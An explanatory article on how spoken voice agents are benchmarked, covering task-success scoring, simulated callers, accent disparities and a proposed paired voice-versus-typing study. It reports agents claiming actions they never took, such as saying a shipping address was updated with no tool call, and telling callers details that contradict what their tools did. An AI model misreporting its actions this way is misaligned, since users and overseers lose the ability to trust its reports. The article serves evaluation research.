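PARADISE, a framework that Marilyn Walker and three colleagues published in 1997, was an early way to score a whole spoken conversation. It assumes that a good system satisfies its users, and that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and how much trouble the conversation took:

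```
performance = α × N(κ) − Σ [ wᵢ × N(cᵢ) ]
κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))
```

κ measures task success. Test users receive a scenario with known correct values, such as the cities and departure time for a train journey. P(A) is how often the system's values match these, and P(E) is how often they would match by chance. If 85% match and 25% would match by chance, κ is 0.8. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or repairs. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights, α and wᵢ, come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings from task success and the costs.

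This lets users' ratings determine how much an extra repair matters compared with a failed task. But users can rate only what they notice, so someone who hears "Done" after the Dina command may be satisfied until Dina turns up at the wrong time.

People may prefer a voice agent that completes fewer tasks than another. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants each carried out a scenario with two unidentified voice agents and chose the one they preferred. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its minimal reasoning setting, ranked first for preference but completed 74.6% of the tasks that required an action, compared with 94.7% for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. People tended to prefer agents that answered quickly, and some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed.

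Newer benchmarks therefore check what the agent did. τ-bench, a 2024 test of text agents, gives an agent a customer's request and a database, then compares the final database with the correct result. An agent that says it has changed an address but hasn't will fail.

### How τ-Voice tests an agent

*τ-Voice*, from March 2026, turns this kind of test into phone calls. It has 278 customer service tasks, with 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. Text agents can attempt the same tasks with the same tools and scoring, so voice and text results are directly comparable.

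The caller is a program that works in several steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the caller's instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the next thing to say. It adds fillers and puts symbols into words, such as "at" for "@".
2. A speech synthesiser reads this aloud in one of seven voices, each with its own accent and manner.
3. The program can add background noise, coughs and remarks to someone else in the room. It then reduces the sound to telephone quality and may drop fragments of it.
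4. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether to say something like "mm-hmm".

The caller normally waits for a second of silence before replying. It reads the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them.

In the "clean" condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and the line has no added noise. The "realistic" condition adds varied accents, noise, interruptions and lost fragments of sound. These were the shares of tasks completed on a single attempt:

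| Agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, but much of its lead over the voice agents probably came from its ability to reason at length before replying, rather than from working in text. GPT-4.1, a text model without this kind of reasoning, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio. Realistic audio lowered the voice agents' completion rates by another 5 to 14 points.

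### Reasoning errors and mishearings

The researchers examined 91 failed calls to see what went wrong. Some came from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed even in clean audio, and the rest came from tasks that most voice agents completed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio. Two people labelled the first serious error in each call and agreed on 84% of the calls before discussing the rest.

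| First serious error | Failed even in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent didn't respond properly or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The researchers chose these tasks for their pattern of success and failure, so the counts don't show how common each error is overall. Still, they indicate that better speech recognition alone would not have prevented all the failures. In one call, for example, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any tool.

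Most of the failures caused by mishearing happened at the start of calls, when the agent had to confirm who was calling. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller spelled them, and then couldn't continue with the task. Fan and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with order numbers.

### Scores since March

The March scores are now badly out of date. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, reproduce the public τ-Voice leaderboard as it stood in October. It includes the March results for realistic audio, which makes the newer scores comparable:

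| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 82% |
| Pine Voice Preview | 75% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus Realtime | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 44% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 42% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (tested in March) | 35% |

The top score is close to the roughly 85% that the best text models had reached by the spring, though text models have since improved too. *τ-Voice* credits reasoning for the largest early jump, 29 points in about two months, which came with Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation itself and can pass difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

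When the work is divided this way, the user may change the request while the second model is still working on it. Jarvis, a program that coordinates the two models, keeps a numbered version of each task and checks that a plan is still current before carrying it out. Replacing another coordinating program with Jarvis, while keeping the same speech and text models, raised the number of completed τ-Voice tasks from 29 to 192 of 278. The gains were much smaller with two other speech models, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33, so good coordination can't make up for every weakness in the model that talks to the caller.

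Scores from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 52.1% in *Artificial Analysis*'s own run. The public leaderboard gives it 67.3%. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports 82.0%, the same as GPT-Live-1, but on a version in which the caller and agent take turns and the agent replies in text. Its makers warn against comparing that figure with official scores.

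### Success without the right action

The score of 29 tasks in the Jarvis experiment shows a weakness in checking only the final database. The older coordinating program passed 23 airline tasks and six retail ones, but none of the hardest tasks, which required it to change the database. Two other combinations of models and software passed the same numbers of tasks. The 29 were probably tasks in which the agent should have refused the request and changed nothing, so an agent that did nothing could pass them. If so, such an agent would score 46% on the airline tasks, more than any of the three voice agents scored with realistic audio in March.

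A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original text benchmark have known problems, including wrong answers and ambiguous descriptions. Later versions may have fixed some of them.

An agent can also update the database correctly but tell the caller something false. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) points out that τ-Voice doesn't check the agent's spoken claims against what its tools did. If an agent moves a meeting to ten o'clock but tells the caller it is at eleven, the calendar is right but the caller will arrive late.

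*EVA-Bench* covers more of these problems. Its 213 scenarios involve airline customers, healthcare staff and people who need IT support. To pass on accuracy, an agent must leave the database in exactly the right state, stay faithful to its instructions and to what its tools returned, and say important details such as codes and prices correctly. A separate score for experience covers timing, progress and whether replies are short enough to follow by ear. None of the 12 systems tested in the spring passed on both scores in more than half of its conversations.

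*EVA-Bench* also repeats each scenario to see whether an agent succeeds reliably. Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but its chance of succeeding every time is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For the typical system in *EVA-Bench*, the share of scenarios it passed at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share it passed every time. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of command every week needs the second share to be high.

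*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems on 144 scenarios, running each scenario five times. Most are calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or deliveries. In the rest, the agent guides a pedestrian through a city using a map that only the agent can see. The agent can't act directly, so it has to work out which way the person is facing and give directions in time for the next corner.

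The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of tasks on a single attempt. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43%, but only 21% when it had to succeed on all three attempts. Its single-attempt score ranged from 20% in banking to 67% in travel, so its average is a poor predictor of how it would do on a particular job. Across the systems, agents misheard about one in six of the account details callers gave to identify themselves.

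The benchmark also shows why researchers can't judge an agent by its conversation alone. Nova 2 Sonic was the best of the five at ignoring distracting sounds and had respectable timing, but it completed only 1% of tasks. More capable agents made more tool calls than the task needed in 50% to 83% of conversations across the five kinds of phone call. The excess was largest in travel, where the right response was usually to do nothing.

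### Differences between speakers

An average can also hide people for whom an agent works badly. *τ-Voice* measured the effect of accents by running the retail tasks with clean audio, first with its American voices and then with its more varied ones:

| Agent | American voices | Varied voices | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48% | 30% | −18 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 71% | 60% | −11 |
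| Gemini Live 2.5 | 45% | 44% | −1 |

Gemini was almost unaffected, while Grok lost over a third of its successes. So the choice of agent could matter a great deal to someone with an accent like these.

The voices were synthetic, though, and differed in more than accent. *EVA-Bench* criticises *τ-Voice* for also changing the caller's personality. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives voice descriptions adapted from public *τ-Voice* prompts. The Bengali caller is slow and distracted and sounds "far away", the Senegalese caller is in a hurry, and another caller is an American woman in her eighties who needs help with technology. An agent that does worse with the Bengali voice might be struggling with the accent, the distance or the pauses.

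*EVA-Bench* varies accent, noise and manner separately. Adding accents or noise still lowered some average scores by up to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop varied by system and by what the score measured. These callers were synthetic too, so the results can't show how the agents treat real people.

Studies of real speakers have mostly measured speech recognition. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recognisers from five large technology companies on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those recognisers are long out of date, but *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that real-world accents, emotion and noise still cause newer ones to fail in ways that tests on clean speech had missed.

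Software that helps some speakers may make things worse for others. In the 2025 study of people with speech disorders, unguided correction by a language model nearly doubled the word error rate on one collection. An agent is also more likely to interrupt people who stammer or pause for a long time before they finish a command, even if it recognises every word.

A speech recogniser might transcribe older speakers less accurately. Older speakers might also describe an app differently from its designers or struggle to answer a rapid series of questions. Word error rate measures only the first of these. To find out whether speakers got the right result, researchers need to test with real speakers and check what the agent did.

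### How few tests combine real speech and real results

Negi and colleagues reviewed 91 evaluation works published up to October 2, 2026. Only 13 checked the agent's actions or the results of those actions, and 10 of those 13 used a simulated user or environment.

Negi and colleagues also looked at the 21 benchmarks that tested the outcomes of tasks. Only five used real human speech. One of these, Full-Duplex-Bench v3, ran the agents' tool calls against simulated services. WearVox and VG-Bench compared the calls a model proposed with the correct ones but didn't run them. Choosing the right tool can be much easier than getting the complete call right. In one report the team audited, a model scored 82.5% for its choice of tools but only 33.0% for complete calls.

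The exact counts depend on some judgement. An AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, and one author accepted each batch without a second person checking the selection. A paper that checked outcomes but didn't say so would count as one that didn't check them. Still, 13 of 91 is low enough that a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion that most published scores for voice agents can't show whether a person who gave a spoken command got the right result.

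### Why a cooperative caller hides the problem

A simulated caller follows written instructions that specify exactly what the user wants. *τ-Voice* acknowledges that its caller is more patient than a real person and has a perfect memory. If the caller gives the Dina command and the agent asks which meeting to move, the caller takes the answer, "the budget review", from its instructions. If the agent then asks five more questions, the caller patiently answers those too.

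When such a caller leaves out a detail, the agent needs only one extra turn to ask for it, and the answer nearly always fixes the error. An agent that asks far too many questions could therefore do well on the benchmark and still annoy its users.

The simulated caller also leaves things out for different reasons than a person does. People omit what seems obvious to them, while the language model playing the caller has the full instructions and selects what to reveal. Some of *τ-Voice*'s retail tasks include ambiguous requests or customers who change their minds, but even these tasks have a settled answer that the caller can eventually give. The simulated caller therefore can't fully reproduce someone who hasn't decided whether Dina should agree before the others hear about the new time.

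Real people also change their minds while the agent is working. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark callers rarely do this, so they wrote 80 scripts in which the request changed or the user interrupted, and ran each one three times. With all its checks in place, Jarvis handled every run correctly. Without the check that a plan was still current, it carried out an outdated action in 72 of the 240 runs. An agent with this fault could still score well on a benchmark whose callers always wait.

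Quality control removes more of this untidiness. *EVA-Bench* gives its simulated caller a decision tree that "eliminates ambiguity" about its goal, and automatic checks discard a conversation if the caller strays from that goal. In a test of four systems, this happened in 12% of trials. *Artificial Analysis* reruns calls in its newer version of *τ-Voice* if the caller contradicts its instructions. These checks make the scores fairer, because an agent shouldn't fail for a mistake in the simulation. But real users also contradict themselves, and agents have to handle that.

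Using real people doesn't solve this if they have a script to follow. In the dental booking example in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant gets a card with instructions to give a member number, ask for Tuesday at 9:30, take the earliest free morning if that time is taken, and have the agent read the booking back. Someone calling a dentist without the card might forget to say that only mornings are possible. The scoring rules allow natural changes of mind but exclude conversations in which the participant never asks for something the scenario requires, which removes the kind of mistake people make in casual commands.

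Simulated callers can also make agents look worse. In 10% to 21% of the failed *τ-Voice* calls that researchers examined, the simulated caller made the first serious mistake. The high success rates in the arena may also be partly due to easier tasks. But for casual commands in particular, a patient caller with a fixed goal probably makes the agent look better than it is.

There is some evidence that agents struggle with ambiguity even when they do well on other tasks. CAR-bench tests in-car assistants. On its *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% of ordinary tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of tasks that required it to resolve an ambiguity. The two groups contain different tasks, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference.

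### A test with the same people and the same goals

Existing studies each supply part of a better test. The chart study compared what people said and typed but didn't measure whether an agent acted correctly. The programming study checked the results but let students choose whether to speak. Talk2Agent gave agents real computer tasks, but its scripts preserved the task details. Negi and colleagues suggest replaying recorded human requests to an agent and then checking the state of the system. This would help if the recordings came from people pursuing their own goals.

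A test of casual commands could work like this:

1. Each participant uses a practice account with a calendar, contacts and messages for a few days, so that they have things they would naturally leave unsaid.
2. The researchers show each goal without words to copy, for instance as a picture of the calendar before and after a change. Participants also contribute a few goals of their own.
3. Participants give each command twice, once by voice and once by keyboard, two weeks apart. A random half start with voice.
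4. After each command, but before seeing the result, the participant records what should change, what must stay the same, what doesn't matter and what they hadn't decided.
5. The same agent carries out both commands several times, each time on a fresh copy of the account as it was when the participant first gave the command.
6. A program compares the result with the participant's record. The participant then judges any unclear differences without knowing which command produced them.

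Asking people to record what they want before they give the command would encourage them to think the request through, making it less casual. If they were asked after seeing the result, they could adjust their wishes to fit what the agent did. If the records from the two sessions differ, the person's goal has changed, and the researchers should analyse that pair separately.

Some participants will remember their first wording. The researchers can check whether this affects the results by comparing speech with typing in the first session only, when half the participants spoke and half typed. This comparison is less precise because it is between different people, but no one has practised the goals yet.

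To find out where spoken commands fail, the researchers should also run the agent on an exact human transcript of each recording. The total loss then divides into two parts:

```
typed success − spoken success
    = (typed success − success with exact transcript)
    + (success with exact transcript − spoken success)
```

Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of typed commands, 70% of exact transcripts of spoken commands and 62% of the recordings. The 10-point drop from typed commands to transcripts would come from what people say and how they phrase it, and the 8-point drop from transcripts to recordings would come from how the system processes the sound. An editor could then rewrite the transcripts in tidy sentences without adding any facts. If success rose to 76%, phrasing would account for 6 of the 10 points, and missing details would probably account for most of the other 4.

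In the first round, the agent shouldn't be able to ask questions, because the aim is to measure the command alone. A second round should let it ask, with the same person answering in the same medium. Some of the spoken commands should come from people who are walking or cooking. If they don't answer, the agent has to proceed or wait, as it would in real life. The researchers should count questions, delays and unwanted changes separately, since an agent could avoid mistakes by asking about everything.

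The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that typing succeeds and speech fails for 20% of pairs, and the reverse happens for 10%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 233 independent pairs. Pairs from the same person aren't independent, so a study of 60 people with 12 goals each would be safer. Comparing groups of speakers would take many more people.

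Those groups should include people with different accents, ages and speech impairments. Each person's typed commands provide a baseline that helps separate trouble understanding their voice from trouble with the task. This baseline is imperfect for people who also find typing difficult, and they may prefer a voice agent even if it makes more mistakes. If the agent does equally well for two groups when given exact transcripts but not when given recordings, it is failing to recognize one group's speech as accurately as the other's.

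People who know they are in a study may speak more carefully than usual, so the measured gap between voice and keyboard could be smaller than the gap in everyday use.
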